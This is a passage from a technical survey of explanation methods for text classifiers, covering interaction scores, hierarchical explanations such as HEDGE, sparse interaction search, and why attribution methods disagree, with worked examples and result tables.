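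The choice of output matters even more for interactions than for single words. Suppose that two words each add 3 to the log-odds, with no interaction. The probabilities are 0.5 for the empty text, 0.953 for each word alone and 0.998 for both, which gives an interaction of −0.41 in probability. The words look redundant only because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

Sarpong and Commey describe two alternatives, the Shapley-Taylor index and Integrated Hessians, which measures interactions through second derivatives along a path. When limited to pairs, the Shapley-Taylor index gives −1 for "not", −3 for "bad" and +6 for the pair, which sum to the log-odds of 2. *TT-FSI* (2026) describes another index, Faithful Shapley Interaction, as the scores that best reproduce the model's outputs under Shapley weights. It gives the same three numbers here. The indices differ once three words interact. If an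 effect of 6 appears only when all three words are present, it adds 3 to each pair's Shapley interaction index but 2 to each pair's Shapley-Taylor index.

### Where the tree comes from

A 20-word review has 190 pairs of words, too many to read as a list. A tree that joins two groups at a time has only 19 joins, and a reader can follow it from single words up to the whole text.

The tree can come from a parser, a program that analyses grammar. Integrated directional gradients, a method from 2021, scores each phrase in such a tree by summing the output's gradient in the direction of the phrase's tokens. A parser's tree is the same for every classifier, which makes classifiers easy to compare, but a classifier may not group words as grammar does. In "never fails to impress", a parser joins "fails" to "to impress" before it adds "never", so the tree does not contain "never fails" as a span.

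The other approaches use the classifier's own outputs. ACD, Singh and colleagues' version of contextual decomposition, starts with single words and merges them into larger groups. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020) introduced HEDGE (Hierarchical Explanation via Divisive Generation), which splits the whole text into progressively smaller spans, in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*. They tested it on BERT and two older kinds of network.

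### How HEDGE splits a text

HEDGE begins with the whole text as one span and repeats the same steps until only single words remain:

1. For every possible cut in every current span, compute the interaction between the two parts.
2. Make the cut with the lowest interaction.
3. Score the two new spans.

"Not bad overall" can be cut in two places. The interaction across "not bad | overall" is 2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 0, and across "not | bad overall" it is 2 + 1 + 3 + 0 = 6. HEDGE cuts where the interaction is smaller, so it separates "overall" first and keeps "not bad" whole until the next step. HEDGE uses the probability of the predicted label instead of the scores in this example, which gives interactions of 0 and 1.06 and the same tree.

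To score a span, HEDGE runs the classifier on that span alone and takes its margin over the next-best label:

score(span) = f(predicted label | span) − highest f(other label | span)

When scores are differences in probability, "not bad" scores 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76, "overall" scores 0, "not" scores −0.46 and "bad" scores −0.91. The tree shows that two words with negative scores form a phrase with a positive score.

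Once the text is divided into several spans, the Shapley interaction index treats each span as one player, and the number of sets T doubles with every cut. HEDGE avoids this growth by considering only m neighbouring spans, on the assumption that words interact mostly with those nearby. Padding tokens replace everything outside the neighbourhood. Chen, Zheng and Ji set m to 2, so each candidate cut involves at most four sets T and 16 runs of the classifier. Building the tree for a 20-word review involves 190 candidate cuts and up to about 2,700 runs if the program reuses no outputs. Only the scoring takes computation proportional to the length of the text, although Chen, Zheng and Ji say this of HEDGE as a whole.

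Chen, Zheng and Ji say that HEDGE cuts at the weakest interaction, but their published formula picks the lowest value, which can be a strong negative interaction. Suppose a review reads "dull but not bad", "dull" adds 5 to the log-odds for "negative", and the classifier ignores "but". The predicted label is "negative", with log-odds of 5 − 2 = 3. The formula gives 3 − 5 + 2 + 0 = 0 for cutting off "dull" and 3 − 6 − 3 + 0 = −6 for cutting between "not" and "bad". It therefore separates "not" from "bad" first, although their interaction is the strongest in the text. It makes the same choice with probabilities instead of log-odds. Taking the smallest absolute value would keep "not bad" together.

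### Merging upwards

The same interaction scores can also be used to build a tree from the bottom up, by repeatedly merging the two neighbouring spans that interact most. This gives the same tree for "not bad overall", but Chen, Zheng and Ji report that it works worse in general than splitting from the top down. In their example, which uses an LSTM and the phrase "a waste of good performance", splitting isolated "waste of good" partway through, but merging did not put "waste" and "good" in the same span until the last step. Their explanation is that the bottom of the tree has many more spans, so the neighbour approximation makes larger errors, which accumulate as merging continues.

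Small words between the important ones are probably another reason. In "not a bad film", suppose that the classifier ignores "a" and "film". Every pair of adjacent words then has an interaction of 0, because "not" and "bad" are not adjacent. Merging upwards therefore has no basis for choosing a pair and may join "bad" to "film" first. When splitting downwards, the interaction between the two sides of a cut is 0 just before "film" and 6 on either side of "a", so the method cuts off "film" and keeps "not a bad" whole.

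Splitting has its own risk, because it never rejoins words that an early cut separates. One example sentence is also weak evidence that either direction is better in general.

### HEDGE's results

Chen, Zheng and Ji deleted the top-scored 20% of words from film reviews and measured the average fall in the predicted label's probability, where a larger fall is better.

| Method | BERT: SST | BERT: IMDB | LSTM: SST | LSTM: IMDB |
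|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE | 0.479 | 0.411 | 0.458 | 0.783 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.464 | 0.335 | 0.441 | 0.630 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.462 | 0.355 | 0.450 | 0.757 |
| L-Shapley | 0.435 | 0.347 | 0.431 | 0.637 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.411 | 0.223 | 0.360 | 0.542 |
| LIME | 0.134 | 0.060 | 0.444 | 0.764 |

HEDGE comes first in every column, though only by a small margin on SST. When Chen, Zheng and Ji deleted fewer words, leave-one-out did better than HEDGE. They suspect this is because leave-one-out picks single words by the same criterion that the test uses. LIME's very low scores on BERT are harder to explain. Leemann and colleagues later found that LIME did about as well as KernelSHAP in a deletion test on a small BERT trained on IMDB, so the low scores may come from how Chen, Zheng and Ji ran LIME.

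The more important limitation is that this test would give the same result for any tree over the same words. It uses only the scores of single words, which HEDGE computes by running the classifier on each word alone.

The cohesion test does evaluate spans. It takes the highest-scored span in a review, puts its words back at random places in the rest of the text, and measures how far the predicted label's probability falls, averaged over 100 shuffles. On an LSTM, the fall was 0.020 for HEDGE and 0.015 for ACD on SST, and 0.050 and 0.038 on IMDB. On BERT, the falls for HEDGE were much larger, at 0.124 on SST and 0.103 on IMDB. Chen, Zheng and Ji conclude that BERT relies more on context, which is plausible, but scattering almost any phrase through a sentence disrupts it, and longer phrases cause more disruption. A comparison with random spans of the same length would show how much of the fall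 is due to HEDGE's choice of span.

In the last experiment, nine online workers saw only the top word or phrase (up to five words) from each of 100 IMDB reviews and guessed the label the classifier had given. For an LSTM, the share of correct guesses was 0.89 with HEDGE, 0.85 with LIME, 0.82 with leave-one-out, 0.78 with sampled Shapley values and 0.68 with ACD. HEDGE's lead over LIME is about four reviews. HEDGE can also show a phrase where LIME shows a single word, which gives workers more information, although showing phrases didn't help ACD.

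With HEDGE on BERT, the share fell to 0.75, even though BERT was the most accurate classifier. Chen, Zheng and Ji see a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Alternatively, BERT may use evidence from across the review, which five words cannot convey. The researchers tested only HEDGE on BERT in this experiment, so it is unclear whether 0.75 is a poor result or a good one for a classifier that is hard to explain.

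### Scores from a span on its own

HEDGE scores spans in nearly the same way as Direct Feed. With two labels, both rank spans by the classifier's output on the span alone. Jin and colleagues found Direct Feed weak on BERT, yet HEDGE beat every competitor in the deletion test.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Direct Feed was almost level with leave-one-out in Jin and colleagues' test of word scores, and HEDGE was almost level with it on SST. Chen, Zheng and Ji did not include SOC, the method that did far better on BERT in the earlier study.

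The tests also measure different things. Jin and colleagues' correlation with bag-of-words weights uses every word's score, including the arbitrary scores that a classifier may give to "the" or "of" in isolation. The deletion test depends only on which words rank highest, about four in a 20-word review. A method that reliably finds "superb" and "dreadful" but scores the other words poorly can therefore do well on the deletion test and badly on the correlation.

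A later comparison in *PE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) supports this reading. It ran SOC and HEDGE on BERT with short film reviews. Deleting the 10% of words ranked most important lowered the label's probability more with SOC's ranking than with HEDGE's (0.102 against 0.087), but at 20% HEDGE's ranking lowered it more (0.134 against 0.117). Neither method has a clear advantage at finding important words. These results are little evidence of how well each method scores long phrases, where the choice between scoring a span in isolation and scoring it in varied contexts may matter more.

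### Sharing credit within a given tree

Some methods use a given tree to divide credit among words. Owen values, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, are Shapley values that restrict the order in which words arrive. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) defines them as averaging only over orders in which the members of each group are consecutive.

Suppose that a classifier's log-odds are 3 if a review contains at least one of the words "great", "superb" and "masterpiece", and 0 otherwise. Shapley values average each word's contribution over all six orders in which the words can be added, so each word gets 1. If "great" and "superb" form a group, only the four orders that keep them together count. "Masterpiece" comes first in two of these and gets 1.5, while the other two words come first in one each and get 0.75. The group counts as one player, so its total is the same as that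 of "masterpiece".

The partition explainer in SHAP, a widely used software library, applies the same idea at every level of a tree. With a balanced tree, the number of classifier runs needed for an exact result grows with the square of the text's length instead of doubling with each added word. For linear models, the scores equal ordinary Shapley values.

The scores depend on the tree. For text, SHAP by default builds the tree by grouping tokens based only on the string, without using the classifier. It can also replace a run of hidden tokens with a single mask token, which shifts the positions of the words after it. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) uses a multi-level version of Owen values to follow the structure of long documents.

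Owen values are still additive and do not show interactions. In "not bad overall", "not" has a value of 2 and "bad" has a value of 0, whichever two neighbouring words are grouped. As with ordinary Shapley values, these scores do not show that "not" reverses the effect of "bad".

### Words that are far apart

A tree of adjacent spans poorly represents "I would not, whatever the posters say, call this film good". The smallest span that contains both "not" and "good" is nine words long. If the classifier ignores the other seven, every cut between "not" and "good" has the same penalty. A reader sees a long negative span with no indication that its score depends on the first and last words.

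*A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement that grouped words be adjacent. Its method, HE, can join "not" directly to "good". HE searches through combinations of words, so its running time grows with the cube of the text's length.

Poincaré Explanation (PE) also allows groups of non-adjacent words but is designed to be faster. It places the words in a hyperbolic space, which suits branching structures such as trees because its volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. Chen, Li and colleagues train two projections into this space. One places texts near a point that represents their label, and the other makes distances match those in a grammatical tree. PE then merges groups in order of a score that combines these distances with the classifier's response to deletion.

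Chen, Li and colleagues call the deletion part an estimate of the Shapley value, but it is the leave-one-out score. They justify this estimate partly by noting that attention alone does not depend on word order. However, the orders in a Shapley value determine which other words are present, not how the words are arranged in the sentence. The leave-one-out score can be far from the Shapley value, as it is for "not" and "bad".

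The table gives the average fall in BERT's probability after deletion on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, and the time to build a tree for a longer Yelp review. One version of HE takes its word scores from LIME and the other from leave-one-out.

| Method | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | Seconds per Yelp review |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE | 0.304 | 0.352 | 2.2 |
| HE with LIME | 0.075 | 0.195 | 20.4 |
| HE with leave-one-out | 0.062 | 0.117 | 16.2 |
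| HEDGE | 0.087 | 0.134 | 70.3 |

The gain in speed is large and easy to believe, but the deletion results are puzzling. PE's word scores combine leave-one-out with the two kinds of distance, and removing leave-one-out hurt them most. If leave-one-out is the main reason PE does well, the version of HE that also relies on it should not have done so much worse. HEDGE also scored only 0.134 here, compared with 0.479 in its original study on SST, whose sentences come from Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Differences in implementation probably account for part of PE's lead.

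PE's trees also depend on the weight given to grammar. For the question "What is the temperature at the center of the earth?", raising that weight from 0 to 0.5 grouped "center" with "temperature" and "earth". Chen, Li and colleagues consider the new grouping more convincing, but the classifier had not changed.

Even a tree with separated groups cannot show every pattern, because any two groups in a tree must either be nested or share no words. In "not funny or clever", "not" reverses both "funny" and "clever", but a tree cannot hold both "not funny" and "not clever" because they overlap and neither contains the other. Interaction scores also have no direction. The score of 6 for "not" and "bad" would be the same if "bad" modified "not". *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* (2023) addresses this by replacing the tree with a graph of arrows between words.

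### A short list of interactions

A list of interactions can include overlapping pairs and words at any distance from each other, as long as a method can find the few that matter. A 300-word review has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. Kang and colleagues say earlier methods could handle at most about 20 inputs, and their method, SPEX, handles about 1,000.

SPEX describes the classifier's outputs with a Fourier transform, which has one coefficient for each set T of words:

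F(T) = (1/2^n) Σ_S (−1)^(number of words in both S and T) × v(S)

For "not bad overall", the coefficients are −0.5 for the empty set, −1 for "not", 1.5 for "not" with "bad", and 0 for the other five sets. The coefficient of 1.5 is a quarter of the interaction, which is 6. The three nonzero coefficients are therefore enough to reproduce all eight outputs. SPEX likewise assumes that, in long texts, only a few coefficients are large and that these involve few words.

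SPEX chooses which words to mask so that each measurement gives the sum of many coefficients. If only one of them is large, the sum is close to that coefficient. SPEX then changes the masks in a planned way, and the coefficient keeps or reverses its sign depending on which words it involves. The pattern of signs identifies those words, and an error-correcting code, a standard tool for repairing garbled messages, compensates for noise. For 100 inputs and interactions of up to five words, this takes about 20,000 runs of the model. Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse.

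In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used another regularity to reduce the number of model runs about tenfold. They dropped one member from each of the largest interactions in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, and more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the largest interactions. Decision trees are good at learning such nested patterns, so ProxySPEX fits a collection of them to the model's outputs on masked texts and reads the interactions from the trees. On film reviews of 256 to 512 words, classified by DistilBERT, it was about three times as fast as SPEX for equally accurate explanations. It still needs many model runs, and the largest setting in the experiments uses more than 16,000 masked copies of a 256-word review.

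ProxySPEX predicted the classifier's outputs on new masked texts better than a linear model did. About half the words were hidden in those texts, and in most of the texts it learned from. The interactions it found therefore describe how the classifier treats reviews with many words missing, and some may not matter in the complete review.

Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, improved on ProxySPEX with a faster and exact way to read interactions from the trees. Their method, ProxySHAP, can also estimate what the trees missed and correct for it. The correction helps with fewer than about 30 features, but in longer texts its random error can outweigh the benefit unless the model is run very many times. Across 54 datasets, most of them tables, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a version of KernelSHAP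 for interactions. Computing exact interactions for a language model requires running it on every subset of the words. Thies and colleagues did this only for inputs of up to 25 features, so ProxySHAP's accuracy on long reviews is less certain.

The clearest check of such an interaction used GPT-4o mini. Kang and colleagues gave it a trolley problem with an obvious answer, because the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, and it answered wrongly 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley", whereas SPEX found a strong interaction among those two words together with "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" had little effect, but replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to near zero.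 Replacing only "pulling" and "lever" would be a useful further test, since those two words might account for the change on their own.

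## Where the methods disagree, and why

The table lists the scores that different methods give "bad" in "not bad overall". All the scores are in log-odds for the positive label and describe the same classifier.

| Method | Score for "bad" | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +3 | How far does the output fall if we delete "bad" from this text? |
| Input marginalisation | +1.63 or +0.14, depending on the language model | How does "bad" compare with the words likely to stand in its place? |
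| Shapley value | 0 | What does "bad" add on average, over all orders of adding the words? |
| SOC | −1.6 | What does "bad" add on average when the words around it vary? |
| Direct Feed | −3 | What is the output for "bad" by itself? |

These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. Leave-one-out measures the effect of "bad" with all the other words present, while Direct Feed measures it with none of them. The difference, 6, equals the interaction between "bad" and the rest of the text. If the classifier only added up word weights, every method in the table except marginalisation would give "bad" the same score.

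### Scores read from inside the network

Studies that compare methods usually include several scores that need access to the network's internals. The simplest is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a token's vector changes slightly. Its size measures how sensitive the output is to the token, but not whether the token raises or lowers the output. Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the token's vector and sums the products, which gives a signed estimate of the token's contribution.

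Both scores use only the slope at the actual input, which can be misleading when the output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at 1 is only 0.034, so both scores make the input look almost irrelevant. Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the slope along a path from a blank input x′ to the real one:

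score_i = (x_i − x′_i) × average slope for x_i between x′ and x

In this example the result is the full 0.993.

The formula −n − 3b + 6nb, which reproduces the outputs for "not bad overall", shows how these scores relate to those in the table. Suppose n and b can take any value from 0 to 1. At the full phrase, the slope for b is −3 + 6 = 3, so gradient times input gives "bad" +3, like leave-one-out. Along the straight path from the empty text, the slope rises steadily from −3 to 3 and averages 0, so integrated gradients give the Shapley value. These matches depend on the formula being linear in n and in b separately. A transformer's output curves in every direction, so they may not hold there.

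Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes it back through the network, keeping the total constant. If a neuron adds up inputs x_i with weights w_i to get z, and has relevance R, then input i receives

R_i = (x_i × w_i / z) × R

Inputs that contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 2 therefore receive 1.5 and 0.5. A common variant boosts positive weights to reduce noise. Transformers also need rules for attention, which AttnLRP supplies, but its software requires a modified copy of each type of model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of for whole layers. These rules covered 99.92% of the steps in 15 very different models. DeepLIFT, a related method, passes back the difference between each neuron's activation on the text and on a reference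 input.

Attention weights describe how much each position draws on the others. Attention rollout combines the weights of all layers into one number per token, on the assumption that attention alone determines how tokens mix. Neither the raw weights nor rollout depends on the label being explained. Multiplying each weight by the output's sensitivity to it makes the score specific to a label and gives it a sign. On reviews and news articles, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found that attention-based scores do not necessarily match the Shapley values of the same tokens.

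### How closely the scores agree

Harbecke and Alt compared OLM with five other methods on RoBERTa classifiers. They computed the correlation between the word scores for each text and averaged it over MNLI, SST-2 and CoLA.

| Compared with OLM | MNLI | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Unknown-word token | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
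| Size of the gradient | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

As expected, OLM correlates most strongly with the other methods that remove a word, but a correlation of 0.60 leaves almost two thirds of the variance unshared. The low correlations on CoLA are consistent with Harbecke's finding that substitution and deletion distort results there in opposite ways. The gradient's size has no sign, so it could not match OLM closely even if both methods were perfect. OLM-S, which measures how sensitive the output is at a position, is a fairer comparison for the gradient, but those correlations were only slightly higher, between 0.29 and 0.37.

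In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of Shapley values with each other and with attention. They trained DistilBERT and an LSTM on five datasets and used each method to score the words in 500 test texts from each dataset. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ averaged 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, excluding attention and pairs of methods with nearly the same algorithm. A τ of 0.11 means two methods order a pair of words the same way about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

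The table gives τ for some pairs of methods on film reviews, which are longer in IMDb than in SST-2.

| Pair of methods | LSTM: SST-2 | LSTM: IMDb | DistilBERT: SST-2 | DistilBERT: IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
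| Attention and integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients and is almost the same calculation, yet the two methods agree only about half as much on DistilBERT as on the LSTM. So something about the transformer makes even closely related scores diverge.

The choice of measure affects how much two methods appear to disagree. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) illustrates this with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." Two hypothetical methods score the word "great" at 1.00 and 0.80 and every other word at 0.06 or less, but they rank the other words in opposite orders. Kendall's τ is −0.43, even though the explanations do not seem to conflict. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores instead of their ranks, is 0.99.

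On DistilBERT, Jukić and colleagues found average agreement of 0.15 by τ and 0.28 by Pearson's correlation on SST, and 0.18 and 0.36 on IMDb. Small differences between unimportant words therefore account for some of the measured disagreement, though even the higher figures are low. But one very large score can dominate Pearson's correlation, so it can be close to 1 for two methods that agree on only one word.

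Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, based their measures on what users look at. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often met disagreement between methods. Most cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign, and 24 of the 25 said the sizes of scores from different methods can't be compared. The researchers then compared six methods on an LSTM that sorts news by topic, using the top 11 words of each text, about a quarter of the average length. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words were the same word in the same rank. This measure is strict, because two methods that only swap their first and second words match on neither. A less strict measure, the share of top words in common, reached 0.61 for the gradient and gradient times input.

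The methods also disagree on newer models. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) compares the top 20 tokens from five methods run on DeBERTa-v3, a later relative of BERT. The average Jaccard index (the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.27, which corresponds to about eight or nine shared tokens out of 20. SHAP and LIME agreed most (0.31), and SHAP and attention times gradient agreed least (0.19).

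They also report that agreement was lowest, at 0.17, for the vague category "general pathological conditions", where the classifier found only 6% of the cases, and conclude that agreement reflects how certain the model is. However, they compared the methods on only one abstract per category. Jukić and colleagues used whole test sets and found nearly the reverse. On SST, agreement averaged 0.24 on texts that the model learned easily, 0.36 on ambiguous ones and 0.30 on hard ones. They attribute this to easy texts containing so much evidence for their label that small changes hardly affect the output. Gradients are then close to zero, as in the 1 − exp(−5x) example, and the importance ranking of the words depends on tiny differences.

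### Different quantities, references and samples

Much of this disagreement arises because, as in the table for "bad", each method measures something different. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) provides a test of this. It trained language models to give explanations that matched importance scores, using LIME for some models and a form of integrated gradients for others. The match improved mostly for the method used in training and hardly at all for the others. If the methods were noisy measurements of a single quantity, training on one should have improved the match with all of them. LIME and integrated gradients also ranked the same explanation highest in only about a fifth of 10,880 examples.

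Most of the scores coincide in an additive model, so the differences between the quantities they measure matter more when words interact. This may be why agreement is so much lower on DistilBERT than on the LSTM. Another result from Jukić and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They trained DistilBERT with a penalty that keeps the vector at each position close to the word's own starting vector, which limits how much the words mix. On SST, this raised the average Pearson correlation between the methods' scores from 0.28 to 0.60, while F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.82. They call the problem entanglement. The penalty produces a different classifier that is easier to describe, so it does not reconcile the methods' scores for an existing one.

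Even a single method can give different results when the reference changes. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Pascal Sturmfels and others in which integrated gradients gave most features of the same input opposite signs when the reference was changed from a blank one to an average one. They add that this is a fault only if the researcher doesn't state the reference, or presents the result as the only correct one. Removal scores depend on the removal rule in much the same way.

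Sampling error limits how closely two methods can agree, regardless of what they measure. In Yang and colleagues' test with 200 samples, two KernelSHAP runs had a rank correlation of only 0.16. By a standard statistical rule, one such run would have a correlation of roughly √0.16 = 0.4 with the exact Shapley values, so even a method that computed those values exactly would appear to disagree strongly with KernelSHAP. Neely and colleagues gave LIME 1,000 samples for texts of up to 240 tokens, so noise probably lowered their agreement figures too. Noise can't explain all the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues still found severe disagreement when they ran their sampling methods until the scores settled, or with far more samples than usual.

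### Preferences for certain words and positions

A method may also favour certain words or positions regardless of the text. *Explanation Bias is a Product* tested for this bias by training BERT and ModernBERT on meaningless text. One of its datasets consists of random rows of 20 full stops and commas, and two others use a few common words and various punctuation marks. The labels are also random, so the classifiers had nothing to learn and performed at chance. The study trained ten copies of each model with different random seeds and recorded which token each of six methods ranked first. An unbiased method should rank each of the 20 positions first equally often.

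On ModernBERT with full stops and commas, the gradient method ranked a token at the start of the text highest far too often. Its position bias was 0.66 on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the maximum), compared with 0.16 for integrated gradients. The top tokens from integrated gradients were spread more evenly over positions, but were full stops more often than commas. The table gives the averages over all six methods.

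| Dataset | Position bias: BERT | Position bias: ModernBERT | Word bias: BERT | Word bias: ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun, article and full stop | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Various punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

ModernBERT had equal or lower position bias and higher word bias in each dataset. Some of the bias must come from the methods, since different methods gave different patterns for the same classifier. But a classifier trained on random labels may still respond more to its first token than to the rest, and a method that gives that token more importance is then accurate. The methods were also ranking tokens with negligible effects. On the punctuation data, deleting the top token changed the probability of the label by about 0.01 at most.

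A second experiment used real sentences and classifiers with F1 scores above 0.98. Each text joined three sentences that all described a cause and effect, or three sentences none of which did. Every group of three appeared in all six orders, so its strongest sentence was equally often in each position. On BERT, the top-scored word still fell slightly too often in the last sentence, especially in texts without any cause and effect. The bias was much smaller than on the random data, which suggests that such biases matter most when a text contains no strong evidence.

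### Copies of the same classifier

Scores can also differ because the classifiers differ. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers on the same data, using four models of the BERT family and four datasets. Both copies in a pair started from the same pre-trained model, but the layers on top started from different random numbers. The two copies gave the same label to the vast majority of texts, and for those texts the researchers compared the top quarter of tokens from each copy, again with the Jaccard index. They also compared one trained copy with an "untrained" version, in which they replaced the top layers with random numbers.

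| Method | Two trained copies | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy inputs) | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

The trained copies' index of 0.65 means that they share nearly four fifths of their top tokens. Two random selections of a quarter of the tokens would have an index of about 0.14. More surprisingly, the other column shows that the gradient's top tokens were as similar between a trained and an untrained classifier as between two trained ones, as if training the top layers had made no difference.

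Two details of the design make this less alarming. Zafar and colleagues randomised only the top layers and left the encoder below them intact, so the "untrained" version processed the text identically up to those layers. They also reduced each token's gradient to its L2 norm, which discards the direction of the effect. A token that strongly affects the encoder's final vector will probably have a large norm however the top layers use that vector. The result is a good reason not to read gradient norms as evidence for a particular label, but it doesn't apply to signed scores. KernelSHAP, which depends on the output for the label, changed a great deal.

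The imperfect match between trained copies may also reflect real differences between the copies rather than a flaw in the method. KernelSHAP uses only a classifier's outputs, so if both copies gave the same output for every partial text, their scores could differ only through sampling error. Any further difference arises because the copies give different outputs for some partial texts. They assign the same labels to whole reviews but differ in how much each word affects the output.

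Suppose a classifier adds up word weights, and one copy gives "great" a weight of 2.8 and "superb" 0.4, while another copy swaps them. Both copies would give log-odds of 3.2 to a review containing both words. Leave-one-out, Shapley values and Direct Feed would agree perfectly on each copy, but the ranking of the two words would reverse between copies. Madsen and colleagues argue more generally that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model out of many equally accurate ones.

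Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no method can avoid this. A ranking of features is faithful if it reflects what each model does, stable if it stays the same after retraining, and complete if it puts every pair of features in order. When two features carry much the same information, some training runs produce models that rely more on the first, and others produce models that rely more on the second. A complete ranking must then either change with the run, which makes it unstable, or be wrong about some of the models, which makes it unfaithful. A ranking can be stable without contradicting any of the models only if it declares the two features tied, and then it is no longer complete.

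The theorem is about a feature's importance to a model as a whole, but the example of "great" and "superb" shows that the same reasoning applies to importance in a single text. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models, which makes reversals rare and gives interchangeable features nearly equal scores. Retraining a large text classifier that many times would take a lot of compute. The average also describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but someone who asks why a review got its label wants to know about the one classifier that labelled it.

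Two studies tried to make text scores more stable by other means. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) added training that rewards robust explanations, and the overlap between retrained copies for attention-based scores rose from 0.33–0.44 to 0.41–0.56. *More Than Words* (2021) scored whole sentences instead of tokens. In one comparison, two retrained copies had the same top sentences for 53% of the texts. Part of this gain is due to chance, because the top quarter of a four-sentence review is one sentence, and two random choices would match a quarter of the time.

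### Whether agreement is evidence of correctness

Researchers have often judged a new score by how well it correlates with established ones. In 2019, for example, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that attention weights do not explain a prediction, since they correlate weakly with gradients and leave-one-out scores. Jukić and colleagues give the reasoning behind this practice. They argue that a trained model can have only one ranking of importance for its decision, so if two methods disagree, at least one of them is unfaithful.

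The scores for "bad" contradict that premise. Leave-one-out and Direct Feed rank the words of "not bad overall" differently, and both correctly describe what the classifier does. Neely and colleagues similarly object that a ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour and that many rankings may be equally faithful. Jukić and colleagues concede that their approach assumes most methods are close to the truth, which nobody can verify, but maintain that agreement adds credibility alongside other evidence.

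*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) recommends trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations fit their intuition for the task. This would replace one unreliable standard with another, because fit with intuition shows that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model. But users currently have little else to guide them. In 86% of responses to a survey by Krishna and colleagues, people either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

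Disagreement reveals an error when two methods are supposed to compute the same quantity. If KernelSHAP and permutation sampling use the same filler and the same output, both should converge on the same Shapley values, so a large gap means that at least one needs more samples. Agreement between them is weaker evidence, because any distortion from the filler would affect both in the same way. Agreement is even weaker evidence when the two calculations are nearly identical. In Jukić and colleagues' tests on the LSTM, DeepLIFT and its Shapley version had a correlation of 1.00, so the second added no information to the first.

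*Explanation Bias is a Product* examines whether the outlier among several methods is more likely to be wrong. For position, the method that differed most from the others was also the most biased in all six combinations of model and artificial dataset, and for word preferences in four of the six. But most of the methods had fairly little bias in these experiments, so the most biased method would usually differ most from the majority. If most of the methods shared a bias, the outlier would instead be the good method.

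Agreement between methods is most useful when they measure different things and have different weaknesses, because a shared artefact is then less likely to explain it. In the study of medical abstracts by Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues, all five methods put "metastatic" among the top tokens of an abstract about melanoma. The classifier correctly assigned another abstract, about nerve and muscle control after speech surgery, to diseases of the nervous system. The only token that all five methods selected for that abstract was "flap". This word has no obvious connection with the nervous system, so an auditor would have good reason to replace it with another surgical term and see whether the label changes.

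## How the methods are tested, and how the test decides the winner

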